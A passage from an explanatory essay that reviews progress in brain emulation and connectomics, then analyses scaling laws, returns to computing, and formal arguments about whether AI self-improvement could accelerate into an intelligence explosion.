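According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the worm's wiring diagram doesn't give the strength of each connection in a living animal or the electrical properties of each neuron. Researchers have measured only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, and OpenWorm fills the gaps with values from related channels in other species. Neurons also influence each other through substances that diffuse outside the synapses, including more than 300 neuropeptides, which no simulation yet accounts for. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't travel as expected from the anatomy. As many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can also differ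 between two worms of the same age.

Recording the activity of all the neurons at once would help fill in the missing values, but nobody has done it. The best recordings capture about half of the neurons in a worm held still, and fewer than a third when it moves freely, because its head swings by nearly twice its own diameter every second. Simeon and colleagues instead trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modeling the biology. The networks could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Predicting for nine times as long would require roughly thirty times as much data, or recordings from about 8,400 worms.

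The worm is strong evidence against Cannon's version of the argument. Allen and Greaves were right that a diagram of the parts doesn't show how they behave. The worm is weaker evidence against Hanson's version, because most of what is missing is the kind of cell-level measurement he asked for, not a theory of how worms make decisions. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so the slow progress also partly reflects how little effort has gone into it.

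### Flies that walk and a cubic millimetre of mouse

The adult fruit fly has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm, and its connectome has already been more useful. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley built a model from the wiring of all the roughly 140,000 neurons in a female fly's brain. When the researchers sent a sugar signal to its virtual taste neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The model also reproduced the circuits behind one act of feeding and one of grooming. As Schons points out, most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test, and the model did not reproduce flight, courtship or learning. Still, applying a simple rule for how neurons respond to an accurate wiring diagram predicted more than earlier work on the worm would have suggested.

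In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a replica of the fly's brain to a simulated body that walks, turns and grooms its antennae. The replica cannot form memories because its connections never change, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). In September 2026 researchers at the Janelia Research Campus, Google and their partners presented a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, illustrated in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). The map contains about 166,700 neurons, according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026). Within days, hobbyists were posting videos of the virtual fly playing computer games.

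In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined those videos and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lacked a full loop from sensing to movement. The maker of one, in which the fly slices blocks in time to music, acknowledged that it was overtrained on a single track and hardly used what the fly sees.

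A virtual animal that moves like the real one is poor evidence that anyone has copied its brain. In a deliberately absurd experiment, *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a worm to the simulated body of a fly. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs, and the hybrid walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, so the knowledge of how to walk on them must have come from the training, not from the worm's wiring.

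Zanichelli and colleagues draw a related distinction between simulating a brain, which means matching its outputs, and emulating it, which means matching them by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary could simulate the writer's style. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, the model would probably invent an answer, while an emulation of the writer's brain would either remember the event or say that it could not.

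Researchers have mapped only samples of mammalian brains. The largest detailed map of mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. It contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software, and proofreaders have so far checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The same project recorded activity in that tissue before slicing it, which makes the data unusually valuable for linking structure with behaviour. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain* describes a simulation of the whole mouse cortex at rest that divides each neuron into many compartments. No complete map of the mouse cortex exists, so the modellers had to infer most of the wiring.

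### How far along brain emulation is

The table below combines figures from Schons and from Zanichelli and colleagues. The dates and budgets are Schons's optimistic estimates, and those for mice and people assume that researchers first succeed with a smaller brain.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | First convincing emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Complete, in about ten animals | About half | No estimate |
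| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking under way | About 70,000 | Three to eight years, about $100 million |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete, female brain and male nervous system | Tens of thousands | Three to eight years, about $100 million |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2 percent of the brain | About 1 million | 2030s, about $1 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than 0.0001 percent of the brain | Very small samples, in patients | Late 2040s, tens of billions of dollars |

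Schons adds that costs could be ten times higher, and that a mouse emulation could take ten years longer and a human one 20 to 50 years longer. Hanson wanted this kind of answer from Linden. Even the optimistic date for a human emulation is about a decade after Kurzweil's, and the pessimistic one is near the end of the century. The first emulations would be built from many individuals' data and would not preserve anyone's personality or memories.

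The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals, halving roughly every five years. In 2023 Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* put the cost of a complete mouse connectome at $200 million to $300 million for imaging, plus $7 billion to $21 billion for people to correct the software's tracing errors. Schons now thinks a mouse connectome might take only about $100 million and five years. One reason is PATHFINDER, a Google program that reduces human checking about eightyfold. Another is expansion microscopy, which uses a swelling gel to enlarge the tissue until its synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. A human connectome would still cost about $100 billion at current prices.

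Recording from living brains has improved faster. The number of neurons recorded, multiplied by how often each is sampled, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years. In 2005, Kurzweil assumed a doubling every year, which would have produced a gain of more than a hundred-thousandfold over the same 17 years. The comparison is rough because he had a broader class of scanners in mind, but premise 1 holds for brain measurement only if it allows exponential growth much slower than he assumed.

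Today's best recordings sample a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second. At the recent rate of improvement, sampling the entire mouse brain 200 times a second is about 25 years away, and the human brain about 50. It may take longer, because light penetrates only the outer layers of a large brain and electrodes damage the tissue around them. Schons expects researchers to instead infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules, a method he calls speculative.

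In 2011 Linden thought that neuroscience had plenty of data and too little insight. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) instead names more and better experimental data as the main need, ahead of hardware or algorithms. This doesn't refute Linden, because researchers still don't know which biological details matter, and until they do, they can't tell which data they need.

Faster computers alone would help little in emulating a human brain, because even unlimited hardware would not show how its neurons are connected. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and ran 120 times slower than a real brain. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its members, but the scan was far too coarse to show single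 cells. Each simulated neuron also had only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as a real one. Schons estimates that emulating a human brain in real time, even with the simplest neurons, would take about 10^19 operations per second. That is a thousand times Kurzweil's figure of 10^16. The difference is ten doublings, or 12 to 17 years at the rate graphics cards have improved since 2000.

### Networks trained without a theory of the brain

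AI developers roughly followed Allen and Greaves's third route, which was to create something equivalent to a brain from scratch. Artificial neural networks are based on a loose idea from 1940s neuroscience, that simple units can add up weighted signals and pass on a result. Developers did not use connectomes or brain scans to design today's large models. Schons compares these models to aircraft, which fly without feathers or flapping wings.

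The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* uses the same comparison to argue against the complexity brake. It describes an imaginary sceptic before the first aeroplanes who lists everything that birds do and flying machines don't. The list would have been correct, but it would not have shown that powered flight was far off. The brain's complexity is likewise only weak evidence about how hard it is to build a machine that thinks. Much of that complexity may exist because evolution had to make something that grows from a single cell, heals itself and runs on food.

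A large language model begins as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, set at random. During training, it receives passages of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words). A program then changes all the parameters slightly so that the word that really came next would have received a higher probability, and repeats this many billions of times. The average error is called the loss:

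loss = average of −ln(p),

where p is the probability the network gave to the correct next word. A perfect prediction has a loss of 0. With a loss of 3, the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing at random between about 20 equally likely words.

Researchers found that the loss falls in a remarkably regular way as networks grow. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a simple formula to it:

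loss = (C₀/C)^0.05,

where C is the amount of computing used in training and C₀ is a constant. Such a formula is known as a scaling law. It holds only if the developers increase the size of the network and the amount of text along with the computing. Multiplying the computing by 10 multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. The table starts from a loss of 3.

| Training compute | Loss | Equally likely words |
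|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 20 |
| 10 times | 2.67 | 14.5 |
| 100 times | 2.38 | 11 |
| 1,000 times | 2.12 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.50 | 4.5 |

Each tenfold increase in computing removes 11 percent of the remaining loss, so each step reduces the loss by less than the one before and takes ten times as much computing. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing. Later versions of the law add a minimum below which the loss can't fall, because no amount of computing makes ordinary text fully predictable.

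Simeon and colleagues found a similar curve in their work on the worm. Each doubling of the data divided the prediction error by about 1.57, an exponent of about 0.65. That curve is much steeper than one with an exponent of 0.05, although the two kinds of error are not directly comparable.

Developers can use a scaling law to predict a network's loss before paying to train it, which gives them a reason to spend more, but the law doesn't predict what the network will be able to do. A model can get slightly better at guessing the next word by picking up a few more facts about football or by learning to follow a proof, and there is no general formula for converting loss into abilities like following a proof. Developers have to test the finished model to find out how much an 11 percent cut in loss matters in practice.

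To produce intelligence, computing power must also be combined with suitable data and a method of learning from it. In the year of the Fudan simulation, Meta used up to 16,000 GPUs to train its language model Llama 3.1. The two projects used similar numbers of processors, although Meta's were of a different type and ran for far longer. Meta's model could converse and write programs because training had fitted its parameters to trillions of words of existing human writing. The Fudan team had no comparable data for setting the synapses in its simulation.

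### What a tenfold increase in computing buys

A team led by the MIT economist Neil Thompson collected decades of records on performance and computing in five fields to look for the same pattern outside language (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*). The records fitted a rule in which multiplying computing power by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to performance. Economists usually assume a power law instead, in which multiplying an input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by another fixed factor.

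| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained by computing | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go programs | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Average error down by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Prediction of protein shapes | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration by BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

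These results are not equally convincing. The chess figure agrees with an estimate by the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. While planning their hardware, they expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed. But whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. An increase of 242 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by about four, so the odds follow an ordinary power law. The weather result is the most informative because its unit is physical. The error of three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 to 3.0 degrees Fahrenheit between 1972 and 2017, while the US weather agency's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017.

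The protein result relies on only five systems, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers the team checked reported how much computing they had used. The oil result is harder to believe. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, and at 43 percentage points for every factor of ten, its success rate should have risen by more than 200 points. The estimate makes sense only when combined with a second one, that the success rate for a fixed amount of computing fell by 14 points every year. The team also dropped three other oil companies because their data were too sparse or unreliable.

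The percentages in the table may overstate the contribution of computing, because algorithms improved over the same years and a statistical fit of performance against computing can count gains from better programs as gains from computing. Thompson and colleagues mention a chess study which found that a modern program running on a single personal computer from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more hardware. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that everything other than computing explains only 12 percent of the progress. To support their claim that computing caused the progress, they cite engineers' tests, such as running a weather model for twice as long and comparing the forecasts. Those tests show that extra computing helps, but not that it caused nearly all the historical improvement.

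Even so, every field in the table had diminishing returns to computing, and so do language models, so exponential growth in computing produces steady progress. For progress to speed up, computing would have to grow faster than exponentially, or better methods would have to get more out of each unit of computing. Thompson and colleagues worried that chips might stop getting cheaper. Every further step of the same size would then cost ten times as much as the last, and buyers would eventually stop paying.

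### Which objections still hold

At the end of 2026, the strongest AI systems converse fluently on almost any subject and write most of the code at the companies that develop them. They often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also solve mathematical problems that specialists could not. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, along with a version that a computer can check line by line. The systems' abilities remain uneven, and METR's tests found them weaker at work that calls for judgment.

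This overturns Allen and Greaves's central claim that nobody could create such software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Developers did it without a theory of the brain, and they still only partly understand how their own networks produce answers. Cannon was right that people can build something intelligent without understanding it, although what they built was not a copy of a brain. Kurzweil was also wrong about how AI would be built, because brain scans contributed almost nothing to the systems that now exist. Of the two exponential trends in premise 1, only the growth in computing power has mattered for AI so far.

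Linden's objection holds up well within his own field. Brain data have multiplied, but researchers cannot yet emulate a worm, and mind uploading by the late 2030s looks even less likely than when he wrote. Efforts to reach greater intelligence by copying human brains still face the problems he described.

The complexity brake is partly right. Its underlying idea, that each further step is harder than the last, matches the measured returns to computing, where each equal step takes ten times as much computing as the one before. But Allen and Greaves were mistaken to conclude that the software would not arrive for a very long time. AI developers have kept advancing at a steady or somewhat faster pace by exponentially increasing their computing and the efficiency of their software. Premise 3 has therefore turned out largely right about where enough computing can lead, but it gives no reason to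 expect the gains to come faster and faster.

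## When each gain in intelligence would speed up the next

Exponential growth in computing power has produced fairly steady gains in AI, so progress would accelerate only if premises 4 and 5 hold, that is, if human-level machines can improve intelligence and each gain makes the next one quicker. The usual argument for both premises goes back to a paragraph written in 1965.

### Good's argument and its missing step

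I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) built a five-step argument on this definition.

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity.
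2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine therefore designs machines better than people do.
4. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine can do the same, and so on, and intelligence explodes.

Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

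Later writers added step 4. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, then that machine, being a better designer than people, should be able to build something better than they could, and so better than itself. One weakness is that Good compared the machine with individuals, while the companies that build AI employ thousands of researchers. A machine could outdo each of them and still not outdo all of them together.

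Running many copies of the machine would probably solve this problem. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day. In an earlier test, AI models used an average of 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives a workforce of about 20 million, though the team says this could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

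Step 5 has a more serious gap. "Better" may mean only slightly better, and the earlier steps don't determine how long each new machine takes to design. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 percent more intelligent, which designs one that is 5 percent more intelligent than itself, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine in this series designs a better one, yet none is more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first. Or suppose every step is a full 10 percent but takes twice as long as the step before. Good's steps 1 to 4 hold in both cases, but neither leads to an explosion. An explosion also requires later machines to take less time to design, or to be larger improvements, than earlier ones.

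### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to make Good's reasoning precise in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers argues that people will get from human-level AI to AI+ if they produced the human-level system by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because people can't have more intelligent children by getting better at it. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning seems extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for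 longer. AI has advanced by machine learning, which favours premise 4, at least for the first few steps beyond human level.

Getting from AI+ to AI++ takes many more steps. Chalmers defines δ as the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ system and its creator. If each system can create a successor that is more intelligent by at least δ, the series eventually passes any given level, including AI++. For example, if each system is 10 percent more intelligent than its creator, a hundredfold increase in intelligence takes 49 generations. The argument depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

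Chalmers concedes that the argument depends on the choice of scale and would almost certainly fail on some, perhaps a logarithmic one, so he restricts it to scales that match our intuitions about intelligence. He also offers a version that avoids the word "intelligence". It requires a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a second capacity that people care about and that rises with the first, such as skill at some kind of reasoning. Whether a particular capacity would rise with the first is an open question, but Chalmers finds it more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

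Chalmers offers little evidence for proportionality. He argues that Turing's design ability seems relatively close to an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. He therefore expects a 10 percent gain in intelligence to lead to a next gain of more than 10 percent. This comparison is weak, because Turing built on other people's mathematics and engineering, and most people have never tried to design a computer. It also covers a much narrower range of ability than the thesis has to cover.

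In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his article. He called proportionality the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had come close, objecting that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule out such a series, because each step must be at least δ. This is correct, but it leaves open whether steps of that size would continue.

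Chalmers also reports a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. It defines a superteacher as someone we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. A teacher who is 10 percent better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and human brains limit how far the process could go. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't make an intelligence explosion plausible. Its defenders need a reason to think that designing AI differs from teaching people, and *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, disputes that Chalmers and Bostrom have given one.

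Even if proportionality holds, it doesn't determine how long each generation takes. At ten years per generation, 49 generations would take almost five centuries. Chalmers therefore adds the premise that AI+ systems would run on much faster hardware than human brains. Faster hardware would make each step short, but it wouldn't make each one shorter than the last. If the steps were equally long, a 10 percent gain in each would be ordinary exponential growth.

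Chalmers uses a separate argument, made by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, to explain how the steps could keep getting shorter. Chalmers calls this the "speed explosion". Suppose that designers need two years to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next doublings take one year, six months, three months, and so on. The total time approaches four years, at which point the speed would be infinite. Chalmers notes that physical limits would end the process before then, and that either speed or intelligence could explode without the other.

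### Chain reactions and recalcitrance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, replaces proportionality with an economic question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asks how much additional thinking ability an AI system gains when it invests its existing ability in larger, faster or better-designed minds, and calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Physicists use k for the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces through fission. A burst of neutrons dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi let k reach 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down. Yudkowsky describes three corresponding futures for AI and the reasoning behind each.

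- With k below 1, an "intelligence fizzle", AI systems soon run out of worthwhile improvements. The reasoning is that exponentially more computing usually buys only linear gains in performance, much as Thompson and colleagues found for chess and weather forecasts.
- With k slightly above 1, an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy. Human minds have been reinvesting their discoveries for centuries, and the result has been roughly exponential growth.
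- With k far above 1, an "intelligence explosion", the first system to achieve lasting returns improves very quickly. People have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, so human history may be a poor guide to minds that can.

Yudkowsky favours the explosion but treats the size of k as an open problem. The growth curves he lists suggest different returns. Chip-makers' research spending has grown exponentially, but chip performance has grown even faster. The number of scientific papers has also grown exponentially, yet he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concludes that no single law of returns covers all these cases, and that researchers should model how each kind of investment produces its results.

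An explosion in this sense need not accelerate. With k fixed at 1.0006, the neutrons in Fermi's reactor doubled every two minutes throughout, which is exponential growth. The doubling time shrinks only if k rises or if each round takes less time. Fermi's rounds were slow because the reaction needed the roughly 0.6 percent of fission neutrons that emerge late to keep growing. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

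Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes an equation with time in it:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise sharply once a system contributes more to its own improvement than people do, a point he calls the crossover.

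If the system supplies all the design effort in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, the equation gives ordinary exponential growth. If recalcitrance instead rises by half each time intelligence doubles, the system gains a third more points of intelligence per year after each doubling, but the next doubling requires twice as many points and so takes 50 percent longer. Each doubling takes less time than the last only if recalcitrance falls as the system improves, or design effort grows more than in proportion to intelligence.

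Bostrom thought that recalcitrance might well be low at the crucial stage, and that a fast transition was more likely than a slow one. But nobody can observe recalcitrance directly, so slow progress despite great effort can always be attributed to high recalcitrance. Nobody can use his equation to make forecasts until someone measures how difficulty changes as a technology improves.

### Why Kurzweil's trend is a different argument

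Good's explosion comes from a feedback loop, whereas Kurzweil's charts plot performance against time. Such a curve can continue without machines doing any research, as long as companies keep hiring engineers and buying better equipment. Kurzweil's law does include feedback from better tools, but people did the thinking throughout the period he measured.

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky separated these ideas into rival schools. The accelerating-change school, as he calls it, includes Kurzweil. Its strong version holds that technology follows smooth curves, so people can forecast when AI will arrive. The intelligence-explosion school holds that once minds can improve minds, progress happens at the speed of transistors rather than human neurons. Moderate versions of the two are compatible, but the strong versions conflict. Anyone who extends today's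 Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, assumes that those machines would not change the pace.

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky recounts asking Kurzweil in person why a chart showed computers matching one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all on the same historical trend. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. He also seemed to suggest that further progress might become harder at the same rate as the machines became better at solving problems.

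Yudkowsky found no reason to expect such a coincidence. If human engineers double computing speed every 18 months, engineers who run on those computers should take 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the next, then 4.5, with the total approaching 36 months. He trusts the direction of change but not these numbers. He imagines minds that think a million times faster than ours, completing a year of thought in 31 seconds, and asks whether they would still need 18 months to produce their next generation of chips. That depends partly on factories and experiments, which don't speed up just because their designers think faster.

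Kurzweil's mathematics later moved closer to Good's. According to Ord, in a 2003 exchange with the writer Vernor Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil favoured an equation in which technology A improves at a rate proportional to A log A. This would follow, for example, if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose slightly as their number grew, in proportion to log A. This equation does contain the feedback, and it again produces double exponential growth.

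Kurzweil's historical trend is not evidence for premise 5, because it came from the work of human researchers, whose thinking speed stayed the same. If machines took over the research and progress still followed the same trend, that would be evidence against premise 5.

### A condition for acceleration

Economists have an equation that allows for both the feedback and the growing difficulty. The economist Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to explain why more and more researchers had not made economies grow faster, and Ord and Chan and colleagues both apply it to AI:

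dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of a technology, E is the research effort going into it at a given moment, and c is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ is 0.5, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes". Jones took λ to be at most 1.

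The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, which economists call fishing out. Dividing both sides of the equation by A makes its role clearer:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β).

If β is 0, the same effort always produces the same percentage growth. If β is 1, each doubling of the technology halves the percentage growth that the same effort produces.

With a fixed number of researchers and β above 0, the growth rate falls steadily, so even exponential growth requires more and more effort. The growth rate of A stays constant only if the rise in E^λ exactly makes up for the fall in A^(−β), which happens when A doubles λ/β times for each doubling of E. This ratio is the research returns:

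r = λ/β.

When research effort grows exponentially, cumulative research effort doubles as often as current effort does, so r is also the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

This is why a smooth historical trend is weak evidence about premise 5. Suppose a technology has doubled in performance every five years for decades. If r is 2, the number of researchers must have doubled every ten years. If r is 0.5, it must have doubled every two and a half years. The performance curve is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires data on research effort.

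So far, people supply the effort, and their number doesn't depend on A. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Let A be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much work it does per unit of computing. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Effort is then proportional to A:

E = kA,

where k is now just a constant of proportionality, unrelated to Yudkowsky's k. Putting this into Jones's equation, and combining the constants into a new one, C, gives

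dA/dt = C × A^(1+λ−β),

and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = C × A^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, growth is exponential. Since β is positive, λ exceeds β exactly when r = λ/β exceeds 1. Premise 5 therefore becomes a claim about r, which researchers can try to measure, although existing estimates for AI software are too uncertain to show whether it is above or below 1.

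Feedback of this kind may have accelerated growth before. Ord describes a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the human population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. In Kremer's model, more people had more ideas, and better technology supported more people. In Jones's account of modern growth, a rising number of researchers sustains exponential growth without accelerating it. If software could do the research, better technology could again increase the number of minds working on it, and copying software would be much faster than raising children.

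Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, rather than for the ratio λ/β. Both have their threshold at 1, but their values usually differ. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.

### Doublings that shorten and doublings that lengthen

Each time A doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes an assumed 12 months.

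| | λ = 1, β = 0.5 (r = 2) | λ = β (r = 1) | λ = 0.5, β = 1 (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| Time to a roughly thousandfold gain (ten doublings) | 40 months | 10 years | 75 years |

In the left-hand column, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings take a total of 41 months. This is singular growth, as defined earlier. In the right-hand column, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the last. The AI systems still improve themselves without end, so premise 4 holds but premise 5 fails.

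However, whether premise 5 fails there depends on what counts as a gain. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, A takes 12 months to rise from 1 to 2, about 9 months to rise from 2 to 3, and about 8 months to rise from 3 to 4. Each step of equal size takes less time than the last, even though each doubling takes longer. The condition r > 1 concerns doublings, which suit computational efficiency but may not suit intelligence, which has no agreed scale.

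The value of r determines whether doublings get shorter, but not how quickly. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is again 2, but the doublings take 12, 10.1, 8.5 and 7.1 months. How quickly they shorten depends on the difference between λ and β, while r is their ratio, so measuring r alone isn't enough to predict when an explosion would happen.

The value of r also doesn't determine how much faster progress becomes when AI takes over the research, an effect that Eth and Davidson (2025) treat separately in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. They expect that soon after AI can do all of the research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. This would cause a one-time jump in the pace of progress, whether the pace then rose or fell.

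The equation shows how large such a jump could be. Suppose that a fixed human staff would need 12 months to double the efficiency of AI software, and that automation suddenly multiplies research effort by a thousand. Even with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the first doubling then takes about ten days. Each later doubling takes 41 percent longer than the last, yet the software becomes a thousand times more efficient in about two years. In this model, progress can therefore be extremely fast for several years even though an r below 1 rules out accelerating returns.

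### What the model leaves out

The derivation assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to do part of it, total effort no longer grows in proportion to A. For example, if a tenth of every project has to wait for people, even infinitely fast AI can't make projects more than ten times as fast. The feedback would become strong only as the share that depends on people approached zero.

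The equation also has no term for the computing power needed to run experiments, for new training data, or for the time needed to train and test each successor. Eth and Davidson regard experiments and training time as the two main obstacles to an explosion driven by software alone. Ord shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

The model also depends on what A measures. The step from A to the number of researchers is secure only if A measures how efficiently existing models run. Most estimates of r instead use the efficiency of training, and better training yields more capable models rather than more copies. To keep effort proportional to A, Chan and colleagues have to assume that a more capable model is worth proportionally more researchers, which they call potentially questionable. The model may greatly undervalue gains in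 capability if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, but it may also overvalue copies, because it counts a million copies of a system as a million researchers even if they all have the same blind spots.

The exponents might not stay constant either. Economists have checked equations like Jones's against growth of a few percent a year, while an intelligence explosion would involve far faster growth and a far larger workforce. Taken literally, the equation implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in no time, which is impossible because some problems have to be solved in order. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits. Acceleration would therefore be temporary, and its importance would depend on how much room for improvement remained when it began.

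Ord also concludes that whether growth is singular depends on how returns behave at every level of A, including levels that nobody has reached. An r of 1.5 measured over the past ten years would be evidence that progress could accelerate from here, but returns might fall soon afterwards. Likewise, an r of 0.8 today wouldn't rule out higher returns later, for example if a new kind of AI made more easy improvements available.

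Finally, the equation describes what AI systems could do if people and machines used every opportunity to improve them. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was a lack of motivation. People might decide against building such systems or prevent others from doing so, and the systems themselves might not want to create successors. Yudkowsky deliberately set such choices aside because he saw little point in designing a system to improve slowly before knowing how fast it could otherwise improve.

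## Whether each improvement is harder to find than the last

Premise 5 depends on r, the number of times a technology doubles when the cumulative research effort on it doubles. To estimate r, researchers need to know both how fast a technology improved and how much work went into improving it. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb gathered both kinds of data for several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as

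research productivity = growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by a researcher's wage, so that pay rises don't count as extra effort. If 1,000 researchers raise crop yields by 2 percent a year, and twenty years later it takes 2,000 to get the same growth, research productivity has halved.

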